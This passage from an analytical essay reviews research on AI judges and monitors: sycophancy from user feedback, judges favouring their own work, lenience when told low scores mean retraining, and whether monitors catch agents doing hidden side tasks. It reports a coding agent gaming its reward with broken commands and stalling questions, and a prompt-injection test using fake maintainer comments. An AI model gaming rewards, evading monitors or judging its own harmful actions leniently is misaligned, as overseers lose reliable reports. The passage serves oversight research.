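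*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had tested several candidate versions on users, who preferred the responses of the one it chose and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that this version was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going.

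These testers noticed the problem even though they were chatting with the model themselves. Unlike ordinary users, they knew OpenAI's written principles for the model's behaviour, which discourage sycophancy. They probably also had less of a personal stake in what the model told them. As OpenAI employees they had a stake in the company, but their warning went against its immediate interest in a successful release.

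Users also deserve some of the credit, since many complained publicly as soon as the update came out, and OpenAI reversed it within days. The A/B test may have missed their objections because it measured reactions to individual responses and overall patterns of use. A user can enjoy one compliment and still find a week of them absurd. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

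OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the test metrics are good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. These measures mostly concern the decision to release a model. They would let outside judges block a release but would not remove users' reactions from training.

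### What caused the sycophancy

OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". Isolating the effect of the thumbs signal would require training the same update without it and comparing the two models, and OpenAI has published no such comparison. The rollback doesn't isolate the effect either, because it reversed all the changes at once.

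The model's instructions may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported a hacker's claim to have extracted them, including a line telling the model to match the user's "vibe" and tone. OpenAI first tried to fix the problem by changing these instructions, which suggests it expected the change to help. But instructions can suppress behavior learned in training, so an improvement after the change wouldn't show that the old instructions caused the problem.

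Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that several teams inside OpenAI examined the update and reached a firmer conclusion, blaming training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. However, the March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same of the last couple of updates. The signal OpenAI added in April therefore can't be the whole explanation.

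Users' preferences had already shaped GPT-4o in other ways. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), as quoted by the blogger ziyunli, describes a method called local user preference optimization. ChatGPT showed people pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Prerelease versions that OpenAI trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. But GPT-4o was popular with users, so engineers kept relying on the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

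User approval can influence a model even if the reward includes no user feedback, such as thumbs ratings. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* points out that a company that releases only the updates users prefer is selecting for user approval, whatever the updates were meant to achieve. This selection is much weaker than training, as is the selection that comes from abandoning versions whose reasoning looks bad.

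The case is therefore good evidence that users can react favourably to a chatbot even when many of them reject its behaviour, and that a company can mistake those reactions for a sign of quality. It is weaker evidence of how much any one signal contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI continued to value such signals. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that in late 2025 Altman wanted the company to make "better use of user signals".

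### Waiting for the consequences

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Users' later ratings might be better because they have had time to find out whether the advice worked. Evidence from Anthropic suggests that waiting would correct only some mistakes.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with the Claude chatbot that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a delusion, call a partner "toxic" or write a message for the user to send to a former partner. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations.

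The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received more favourable ratings than average. Anthropic reports that ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted on the advice or adopted Claude's values. Some users who had sent messages Claude had written said they regretted it immediately. But users who had come to hold false beliefs and apparently acted on them continued to rate the conversations favourably.

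Later ratings can therefore reveal advice that users come to regret, but a user who still believes a falsehood has no reason to lower the score. Bob, who approves of the conspiracy theories once he believes them, is a similar case. The evidence is only observational, though. Few users rate their conversations, those who do may be unusual, and an AI classifier had to infer from the text whether a user had acted.

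Having no personal stake in the outcome doesn't necessarily make a reward model a better evaluator. Sharma and colleagues tested one that developers had explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On invented prompts, it sometimes scored the response with more potential to distort the user's judgement higher than the alternative.

Developers can also use what people do with an agent's work as feedback. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its coding agent, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe releasing new versions to users, observing their responses and converting those into rewards. According to a summary by daily.dev, Cursor can release a new version every five hours. The training made the agent's edits stay in users' code 2.28% more often and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

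Keeping an edit is a stricter test than liking a reply because the user has to deal with the consequences. For ordinary mistakes, the programmer could therefore be a better evaluator than the contractor. If the patch breaks refunds the next morning, she will remove it, but the contractor may never hear about the failure.

But Composer also found ways to avoid bad scores. It learned to issue broken commands, presumably because a failed command produced no edit for a user to reject. It also asked unnecessary questions to put off making an edit. Meta's chatbot had learned to ask too few questions, because its reward came from messages that ended conversations. A patch that hides the duplicate charges from the log might stay in the code for months, earning credit every day that the programmer doesn't notice.

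## Experiments on AI judges with a stake in the verdict

Human raters who differ in their stake usually differ in other ways too, so the preference datasets can't isolate the effect of the stake. AI judges are easier to study because researchers can show a judge the same answer twice and change only the judge's connection to it. AI judges have no financial stake, so researchers have varied other connections. Some have told judges what an unfavorable verdict will do to the model under evaluation. Others have had judges review their own work, or compared how judges treat their own answers, those of related models and those of unrelated models.

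### Telling the judge what a low score will do

If the contractor knew that the shop would scrap its coding agent after one more bad patch, he might hesitate to fail it. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether AI judges react this way. They collected 1,520 answers in advance, split equally among safe and correct answers, refusals, openly harmful answers, and subtly harmful or misleading ones. One subtly harmful answer explains which household chemicals react with one another but leaves out the safety warnings.

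Three judges labelled every answer "safe" or "unsafe" under four sets of instructions, giving 18,240 verdicts. The baseline instructions said only that the judge was a helpful AI assistant. The other three added a short note about consequences. In one, models with consistently low scores would be retrained; in another, they would be permanently withdrawn; and in the last, models with consistently high scores would reach millions of users.

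Let v_i be 1 if the judge calls answer i unsafe and 0 if it calls it safe. The verdict shift caused by a note is then

100 × (1/N) × Σ_i (v_i with the note − v_i without it)

where N is the number of answers. A shift of −5 means that unsafe verdicts fell by five percentage points. The paper emphasises a shift of −9.8 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on subtly harmful answers to requests from a collection called HarmBench. Its unsafe verdicts fell from 33.1% to 23.3%, or by about 15 answers out of 150.

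This drop occurred with the note about deployment, which Gupta and colleagues had expected to make judges stricter. They suggest that training has taught models to avoid conflict whenever an evaluation seems important. A judge that sided with the model under evaluation would also be lenient in all three cases, since deployment is good for that model and retraining or withdrawal is bad for it.

But perhaps any extra text would have had the same effect. The researchers didn't test this with a note of similar length that mentioned no consequences. Two of the notes also describe the evaluation as safety monitoring or a safety audit, which could change what a judge counts as unsafe.

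HarmBench and WildGuard, another collection of adversarial requests, together give 72 combinations of judge, note, benchmark and kind of answer. As their main statistical argument, Gupta and colleagues report that 58 of these showed leniency, and calculate that chance would produce so many less than one time in a thousand. However, they count combinations in which nothing changed as lenient, and even by that definition their detailed results contain 56 lenient combinations, not 58. Unsafe verdicts fell in 46 combinations, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16.

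The calculation also treats the 72 combinations as independent experiments, although they reuse the same answers and all three notes share one baseline. If a judge happened to be strict in its baseline run, it would look lenient under every note. DeepSeek-R1's verdicts could vary from run to run at the setting used, but it judged each answer only once per set of instructions.

The table, calculated from the published figures, shows how many combinations moved in each direction.

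| Judge | HarmBench: fell / same / rose | WildGuard: fell / same / rose |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9 / 3 / 0 | 1 / 6 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 11 / 0 / 1 | 5 / 0 / 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10 / 0 / 2 | 10 / 1 / 1 |

All three judges became more lenient on HarmBench, but only DeepSeek-V3 clearly did so on WildGuard. The deployment note produced DeepSeek-R1's largest fall on HarmBench but made it stricter on all four kinds of WildGuard answer. Of the 46 falls, 21 involved correct answers or refusals, which the judges should have called safe anyway, so the notes made them more accurate there. The paper reports average shifts of −2.2 to −3.5 points for each judge and note, but its detailed results for the two benchmarks average between −0.3 and −2.6.

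The count leaves out a set of general questions called MT-Bench. On these questions, DeepSeek-V3's unsafe verdicts on flawed answers fell from 73.8% to 61.3% with the deployment note, a bigger fall than the one the paper emphasises. But with the withdrawal note, the same judge called 66.3% of refusals unsafe, up from 55.0%, which general leniency can't explain.

Gupta and colleagues also conclude that reading a judge's reasoning won't reveal the effect. They searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4,560 judgments for words and phrases such as "retrain", "decommission", "production" and "consequence", and found none. But a keyword search would miss the same thought expressed in other words. The search also may not have worked as intended, since words as common as "production" and "consequence" would be expected to appear somewhere in thousands of passages about harmful requests.

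The experiment is reasonable evidence that a note about consequences can change borderline verdicts, as other cues from outside the answer can. It is weak evidence that the judges were protecting another model. Developers can avoid the problem without knowing its cause by leaving out the note, because a judge rarely needs to be told what will happen to the model it is judging.

### Reviewing work the judge has just produced

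Developers often ask a coding agent to check its own patch. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared three ways of doing this with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI:

- In same-turn review, the model writes a patch and rates it in a single reply.
- In previous-turn review, the patch appears as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
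- In fresh-context review, the user presents the patch in a new conversation, normally without saying who wrote it.

One experiment used real software problems, for which the projects' own test suites showed whether a patch worked. Khullar and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

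When models rated their own patches, AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in previous-turn review and 0.89 in same-turn review. Given one working and one broken patch, a model would rank them wrongly about 1 time in 100 in a fresh context, 8 times in previous-turn review and 11 times in same-turn review. Ratings of working patches hardly changed, and most of the loss came from higher ratings for broken patches.

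In another test, the researchers planted code comments that posed as instructions from maintainers and asked for insecure practices, such as a database query open to attack. They kept only the patches that followed these instructions, then asked AI judges whether to approve them. In one setting, a judge was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation implied that the judge had written it.

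Some of the most extreme changes came in simulated office work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 after disclosing it itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. A related paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the researchers had forced them to click it. The models hadn't chosen to click, so they had no decision of their own to defend.

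#### Why ordinary tests miss the effect

When Khullar and colleagues put other models' patches where the judge's own would have been, most of the extra generosity disappeared. It was concentrated in cases where the same model had written and rated the patch. The patch's position in the conversation therefore can't fully explain these results, and something about the judge's own work seems to matter as well.

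This makes the problem easy to overlook, because developers usually test a judge off-policy, on a fixed set of examples that other models or people produced. In the off-policy version of the coding test, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in the formats that implied the patch was the judge's own. The paper isn't consistent about which model did the off-policy rating, but this doesn't affect the fall from 0.99 to 0.89, which compares two ways of reviewing a model's own patches.

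Suppose a developer tests a judge on other models' patches, finds that it scores broken ones about 3 out of 10 and working ones about 8, and decides to block anything below 5. If the judge gives its own broken patches a 6, all of them will get through. The test was accurate for the patches in it, but the judge will be used on different ones. An on-policy evaluation, which tests the judge on outputs it has just produced, would show the problem.

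Off-policy tests, in which models judge actions they didn't generate, sometimes detect models' bias toward their own actions. In 200 fixed computer-use scenarios, such as scam emails and fake virus warnings, models gave actions lower risk ratings when the actions were presented as their own.

#### Merely saying who wrote it

Explicitly telling a judge who wrote a patch affected its ratings much less than implying it. When the instructions in a fresh context said that the judge had written an insecure patch, its average rating was typically within half a point, on a ten-point scale, of its average when they said another model had written it.

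*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that labels do matter when there is no correct answer. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients, such as events and settings, from the same list of 200. The models didn't write the stories, so a judge couldn't recognise or favour its own prose. The researchers then showed each judge selections it had previously scored about equally, labelled either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model".

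On a seven-point scale, the judges gave an average of 4.9 to selections labelled as their own and 4.5 to those labelled as another model's, regardless of the selections' true source. All ten judges gave higher scores with the "own" label. The "own" label raised ratings and the "other" label lowered them, compared with the same judges' unlabelled scores.

These results are closer than they appear. A gap of 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 7 corresponds to about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, only slightly more than the half point that Khullar and colleagues regard as weak. A judge may also rely more on a label when it has little other evidence, and flaws are easier to identify in an insecure patch than in a choice of story ingredients. Judging in a fresh conversation that doesn't name the author avoids both effects.

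Khullar and colleagues compare self-attribution bias to the way people defend a course of action because they have committed to it, but they don't show that models work the same way. Letting one model reason more before rating didn't consistently reduce the bias.

Moving the review to a fresh context takes more compute, because the judge has to process the material again, whereas a follow-up question can reuse earlier computation. The programmer can copy her instructions and the record of the agent's actions into the new conversation, so the judge knows what happened without having taken the actions itself. Anthropic's classifier and OpenAI's reviewer already work separately from the agent they oversee. The experiments used short tasks and simple instructions, so it is still unclear how much this separation matters over an afternoon of work.

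### When a judge prefers its own answers

An AI judge may prefer its own answer to another model's, even in a fresh context without names. Researchers call this self-preference when it is systematic. A judge that often chooses its own answers isn't necessarily showing favouritism, because a strong model's answers may be better.

In the first part of their study, Chae and colleagues hid the source of each selection, and seven of the ten judges still gave their own selections higher average scores. The gap was largest for the model Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, effectively zero.

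#### Separating favouritism from guesswork

Comparing a judge's choices with the correct answers might seem to solve the problem, since choosing a wrong answer of its own over a correct one is clearly a mistake. But a judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution, and may choose its own answer by guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Self-preference is then

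P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses the other model's wrong answer)

where the alternative in both cases is the same better answer.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62%. It would have favoured other models' wrong answers with a probability of about 43%, so its self-preference was 19 points. Llama 3.1-8B favoured its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.5%, and the difference was only 0.3 points.

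Across 37,448 comparisons, the judges' general difficulty with hard questions accounted for 89.6% on average of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. About half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, it even preferred other models' inferior summaries to its own inferior ones by about 18 to 23 points.

The remaining bias is a problem if it affects a judge that developers use. It tended to be larger in larger models and was present on some tasks with objective answers. Most of the judges are several generations old, so the 89.6% figure is weak evidence of the size of the bias in current models, though the control applies equally well to them.

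#### Twenty judges and equally good answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, matched answers by quality instead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers that 20 other models gave to 100 questions. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point out of ten. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones from the others. It saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. The bias score is

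share of pairs in which the judge consistently chooses its own answer − share of pairs of other models' answers in which it consistently chooses one named in advance

The table gives five of the results.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline for others' answers | Bias, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
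| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear bias. Seven were poor judges in general, choosing the better answer less than 80% of the time even when the difference in quality was large. Of the other 13, six clearly favoured their own answers, four clearly favoured others' and three were roughly neutral. A model that can recognise a good answer can therefore still be biased, either for or against its own answers.

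Subtracting the baseline can't fully remove the effect of a judge's stylistic preferences, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The baseline includes every pair of other models' answers both ways round, so it is half the rate at which the judge chooses consistently. A judge that likes concise answers and also writes them will often choose its own answer over an equally good longer one and get a positive bias score, even if it would have chosen another model's concise answer just as often.

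The negative scores might have a similar explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could underrate answers because they are its own, or it could favor a style it doesn't usually write in. Matching answers by quality is also imperfect. On deliberately difficult cases, three human experts' groupings agreed 79.8% of the time with the automatic method about which answers were equally good.

Yang and colleagues asked four of the judges that favoured themselves to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then counted the five choices as votes. This reduced the judges' bias by an average of 31.5%. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse. Roytburg and colleagues also found that written reasoning had inconsistent effects.

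#### Medical answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then judged all the answers. Every model favoured its own answers, including models whose answers ranked among the weakest. Answer quality, answer position, medical specialty and explicit knowledge of which model had written each answer didn't explain this self-preference.

This is hard to reconcile with Yang and colleagues' result, in which almost half the judges preferred other models' work. The medical study reports that the size of the bias depends on the judge and on how researchers measure it. The two studies also differ in their judges and subject matter. In medicine, a judge often has to rely on its own beliefs about the disease or the drug to assess an answer, so it will agree with its own answer more than another model would. This may happen without any tendency to favour itself.

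### Relatives and shared mistakes

*Play Favorites* (2025) found that some AI judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave higher scores both to their own answers and to those of other models in the same family, even after adjusting for quality. The study covered more than 5,000 answers and nine judges, and used expert human ratings to measure quality. The results suggest that a company that wants an independent review can't always get one by using a different model from the same developer.

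Yang and colleagues use the term preference leakage for a bias towards particular model families. Models from different developers can also be related. If one company trains a model on text that another company's model wrote, the new model may pick up the older one's writing patterns, and a judge that shares those patterns may favour its output. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't separate family bias from pure self-preference. Some of the 20 models were related, so a judge biased towards its family would also have favoured some of its rivals, which could make its self-preference look smaller than it was.

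Related models can also make the same mistakes. A reader's comment on *llm evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* explains how this could produce self-preference without any favouritism. To mark a multiple-choice answer, a judge in effect has to answer the question itself and compare the results. Two runs of the same model agree more often than two different models do, so the judge is more likely to mark its own model's answer correct. The same would be true of a person marking an exam they had taken earlier.

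A judge that shares an agent's mistakes can approve far more of the agent's wrong answers than an equally accurate judge that is unrelated to it, even if neither judge has anything to gain. Suppose the agent and both judges each get 20% of questions wrong, and each question has one correct option and three wrong ones. If the unrelated judge's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, it will make the same mistake as the agent about 7% of the time (20% divided by three), and so approve about 7% of the agent's wrong answers. If the other judge is a copy of the agent and repeats its mistakes 75% of the time, it will approve 75% of them.

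The remedies for self-attribution bias, such as hiding the author's name or starting a new conversation, don't correct mistaken beliefs that the judge shares with the author. If the coding agent wrongly believes that a payment library rejects duplicate requests, a second copy of the agent will probably approve a patch that relies on this behavior. The shop's tests could expose the mistake, as could the contractor or a less closely related model if they don't share the belief.

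Roytburg and colleagues only partly control for shared mistakes. Their main comparison uses another model's wrong answer to the same question, which may be wrong in a different way, so a judge might prefer its own answer because it finds that mistake convincing. They also ran a check using only answers with the same mistake as the judge's. The results were consistent but less precise, so the judge's preference for its own mistake is unlikely to explain all the remaining bias.

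The difference between favouritism and shared mistakes matters to someone deciding whether to approve a patch mainly because the two need different remedies. New instructions or a different conversation may reduce favouritism, while shared mistakes call for other evidence or a different judge.

### What a model knows about itself

There is also a case for using a closely related judge. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) starts from research suggesting that models have privileged access to themselves. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did, even when the second model had trained on the same data. In another, models explained their own internal workings better than other models could, including more capable ones.

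An evaluator with such knowledge might notice things that an outsider can't. In Christiano's painting example, a model with some access to how it produced its work might be able to say whether it had copied. But a model that can predict its own behaviour may not judge it fairly. An agent might accurately predict that it would hide the duplicate charges and still rate the hidden charges as low risk.

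The experiments on privileged access also compare a model with outsiders, whereas a developer may want to use another model from the agent's family as the judge. That model wouldn't necessarily have the same access to the agent's internal workings. It could still share the agent's values and blind spots, including ones that developers introduced on purpose when they trained the family's character. Garg worried that the best monitor for an agent might therefore also be the one most likely to excuse its faults.

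Garg trained language models to have different characters and had them evaluate the same stories. A judge's character affected its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by authors that shared their character or model family. Sharing a model family also didn't help a judge recognise the author's character.

This is mildly reassuring about favouritism. A judge's character can affect every verdict without the judge giving much extra credit to authors who resemble it. An evaluator with unusual standards is still a problem, whether or not it is related to the agent.

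The result is less encouraging for anyone who hopes that a related judge will understand an agent better, because related judges were no better at recognising character. This is only one experiment, and judging stories is very different from the cases that matter most in oversight. A reader can like or dislike a story without deciding whether its author did anything wrong. Khullar and colleagues found the largest reversals when models had just done something harmful, and Garg's experiment doesn't show how a judge would treat a related model in that position.

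## Experiments on what the judge is allowed to see

An evaluator with nothing to gain can still pass a bad patch because it saw too little of the work or was misled by something it saw. Researchers have studied this by taking judges with no stake in the verdict and varying whether they see only the agent's actions or also its written reasoning, the results of its work, or arguments from other models. Extra information often helped, most clearly when it contained decisive evidence that the judge couldn't otherwise get. But much of it came from sources that could be mistaken or that favored a particular verdict, and judges often trusted them too much.

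### The agent's reasoning

The objections to scoring an agent's reasoning don't settle whether a monitor, which only looks for signs of misconduct, should be able to read it.

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) measured how much seeing an agent's reasoning helps a monitor. METR is an independent organisation that tests AI models, and OpenAI gave it access to the reasoning of some OpenAI models. Each agent had an ordinary task, such as a programming exercise, and a side task to complete without alerting the monitor, which knew only about the ordinary task. The monitor estimated the probability that something was wrong, and METR set the alarm threshold so that 5% of innocent runs would trigger it.

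When GPT-5 had completed its side task, monitors caught it 52% of the time if they couldn't see its reasoning and 80% if they could. METR's summary puts the gain at more than 50 percentage points, but these detailed results show a gain of 28. Seeing the reasoning made much less difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That may be because METR had only summaries of this model's reasoning, or because monitors already caught it very often without seeing them.

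Seeing an agent's reasoning should help a monitor most when the agent's actions reveal little. The strongest monitor mostly missed side tasks that the agent could do largely in its reasoning. But monitors also quite often noticed activity unrelated to the ordinary task and didn't consider it suspicious enough to report. METR describes the work as early. The experiments used six ordinary tasks and nine side tasks, and the agents weren't trained to avoid detection, so catch rates could be lower against agents that were.

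A monitor also depends on what the agent writes down. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model score reasoning for whether a person could follow it and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Leading models did well on both. Emmons and colleagues say these scores describe how models reason by default and can't replace tests against models trying to evade a monitor. OpenAI found that current models struggle to control their reasoning even when they know a monitor is reading it. Models had more control when they were larger and less when they reasoned for longer.

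Reasoning can be uninformative even if the agent isn't hiding anything. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that when models were trained on flawed rewards, monitors often missed cases where a model was exploiting the flaw, because its reasoning looked consistent with what the developers wanted. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna as monitor raised two detection scores by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. In coding tasks, the reasoning that the weaker monitor flagged contained a draft solution that a better monitor could check. In a task where the models judged answers, they rarely mentioned their bias about which model had written an answer, so the better monitor caught no more cases.

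This may explain why reasoning was so useful in METR's test. GPT-5 had instructions to carry out a side task, so it had to think about that task. A habit that training has reinforced, such as drifting towards patches that a contractor overrates, may not require such thought.

An agent can also influence a judge that reads its reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that an agent's stated reasoning can inflate the verdicts of AI judges. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that rationalised reasoning can mislead a monitor even if the agent does not intend to mislead it. It therefore seems safer to treat reasoning as grounds for suspicion than for reassurance. If the coding agent writes that it hid the duplicate charges, the judge has strong evidence that it did, because the admission can only lower the agent's score. But the judge should test any claim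 that refunds still work.

### The results of the work

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, argue that some evaluators should inspect results without reading the agent's transcript. They focus on open-ended goals such as attracting customers, where an agent can describe its progress convincingly while nothing improves. They argue that a more capable judge can't solve this if nothing it reads contains the evidence of success.

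In their experiment, an agent edited a website's sign-up pages over six rounds to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of invented visitors would do so, and ran on a separate network that the agent couldn't reach. Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each change:

- accept it if the agent says it is an improvement
- let a stronger model decide after reading the agent's summary, the files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts, but not the number of sign-ups
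- accept it only if the number of sign-ups rises

Each method ran three times, which gave 18 changes per method. The counts in the table follow from the published rates.

| Who decided | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes accepted | Final sign-ups, from a start of 33.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 10 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 76.7 |
| A judge reading the work | 4 of 10 | 5 of 8 | 86.7 |
| An evaluator seeing the sign-ups | 0 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 113.0 |

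The agent called all its changes improvements, so its reports gave no information about which ones helped. The last row shows no errors because the same number was used to reach the verdict and to check it. The judge wrongly approved some changes, such as a redesigned landing page with a list of benefits, after which sign-ups fell by 23. It also rejected three changes that helped, so leniency does not explain all its errors.

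Park and Choi then gave the agent a task with five written requirements, such as including an email field and keeping the text between 40 and 80 words. Anyone could check these from the files, and the same judge made no mistakes. Half the changes accepted on the agent's own claims still achieved nothing. The judge's errors in the original task therefore seem to come from missing evidence more than from a general inability to judge.

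However, the missing evidence was partly artificial. The judge didn't know the simulator's fixed formula, which was based on features such as page size and text length, so even a judge with a good understanding of real visitors could have made the same mistakes. The study is also a draft with only three runs per method and one agent model.

Park and Choi didn't test an evaluator that saw both the results and the agent's work, so their experiment supports showing results to an evaluator but not hiding the transcript from it. One case suggests that hiding the transcript could do harm. The agent removed the email verification step, and sign-ups rose by seven. The judge rejected the change because it would only add unverified sign-ups, but an evaluator that looked only at the count would accept it. Similarly, if the shop scored patches by the number of complaints about double charges, an agent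 could improve its score by breaking the complaints form.

Reading the work is sometimes enough to judge code. Park and Choi cite *EvilGenie*, a 2025 study in which an AI judge was highly effective at spotting cheating by coding agents, and hidden tests added little. But they also describe work by Advani (2026) on agents that wrongly declared success at tasks with checkable outcomes. No combination of five judges and five sets of instructions reliably detected these failures.

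#### Learning a rubric from known results

Checking the result of every task can be expensive or harmful, for example if it means issuing a real refund just to find out whether refunds work. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) instead improve the judge's rubric in advance, using a set of attempts whose outcomes they know. A model repeatedly revises the rubric so that the judge's verdicts match those outcomes more closely. The judge then applies the final rubric to new attempts without seeing their results.

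Quinn and colleagues care most about undeserved passes, because these let broken agents into use, whereas failing a working agent usually only means another try. On simulated customer-service tasks, the judge passed nine of 52 failed attempts (17.3%) with a general rubric and six (11.5%) with the learned one. The second rate is only a third lower than the first, a difference of three attempts, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half.

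The learned rubric didn't significantly improve the judge's overall agreement with the true outcomes. On shopping tasks, it ranked attempts slightly better than the general rubric did, but the general rubric's scores were closer to the true ones. One small 7-billion-parameter model served as both agent and judge. These results are weak evidence that learning rubrics from outcomes works, though the idea is sensible.

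### Judges that check for themselves but defer to a note

An AI judge with tools can run code, open files and query databases, so it doesn't have to rely on anyone's account of the work. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges stand by what they find. In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge queried the database, confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and scored the work 0.99. The researchers then added a false note saying that an expert had reviewed the work and found it incomplete. The judge again confirmed all 200 rows, but it scored the work 0.70 and failed the agent.

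They repeated the test with four judges and five collections of tasks. Each judge assessed the same work three times without a note and three times with a note that contradicted its usual verdict. In the worst case, the note overturned 40% of the correct verdicts. Judges generally changed their verdicts less often on software repairs with runnable tests than on file-organising tasks.

Brown and colleagues had three models compare how the four judges behaved with and without the note. One of the three models was also one of the judges. In between two thirds and three quarters of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge investigated properly, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note. The other two judges also made up evidence or stopped looking once they found something that seemed to support the note.

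The Claude judges reversed correct verdicts more often when they had taken more investigative steps. Difficult tasks could explain this, since they require more steps and also leave a judge less certain. The other two judges made fewer reversals when they had investigated longer.

#### What made the note persuasive

In further tests on one judge, telling it in a note that a fault existed had far more effect than asking it to check for the fault. Notes also had more effect when they came from an expert or used definite language. A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as neutral text of the same length. Gupta and colleagues' experiment on the consequences of low scores did not include a comparison with neutral text.

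Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work changed about one in ten correct verdicts. On four of the five collections, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success, so leniency towards the agent alone does not explain the changed verdicts.

Some deference to an expert is reasonable. In this experiment, the note was false whenever the judge had been right, which would rarely be true of real expert reviews. When the judge had been wrong, the note was correct. After seeing the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 30% of its mistakes and overturned 18% of its correct verdicts. But only about a third of the helpful changes that the researchers examined came from a better investigation.

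A one-line warning not to rely on earlier reviews cut the harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but also cut the helpful corrections from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues emphasise the lost corrections. Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how often the judge is right without a note. If that probability is a, the warning raises accuracy when

0.13 · a > 0.18 · (1 − a)

which is true whenever a is above about 58%. For a reasonably good judge that receives notes like these, the warning is therefore a clear improvement. It might work less well on other kinds of misleading information, because the researchers wrote it knowing what the note would be like.

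A judge with no stake can therefore repeat the opinion of someone who has one. If the programmer wants to go home and writes on the request that she has already checked the patch, a contractor might defer to her even though he has full access to the database. The shop could ask him for a verdict before showing him her comments.

### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge with no stake in either answer sees both arguments and chooses between them. Each debater wins if the judge chooses its answer, so it has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Like the pairing of a rewarded monitor with a neutral verifier in Li and colleagues' game, debate is meant to use one party's stake while keeping the final decision disinterested.

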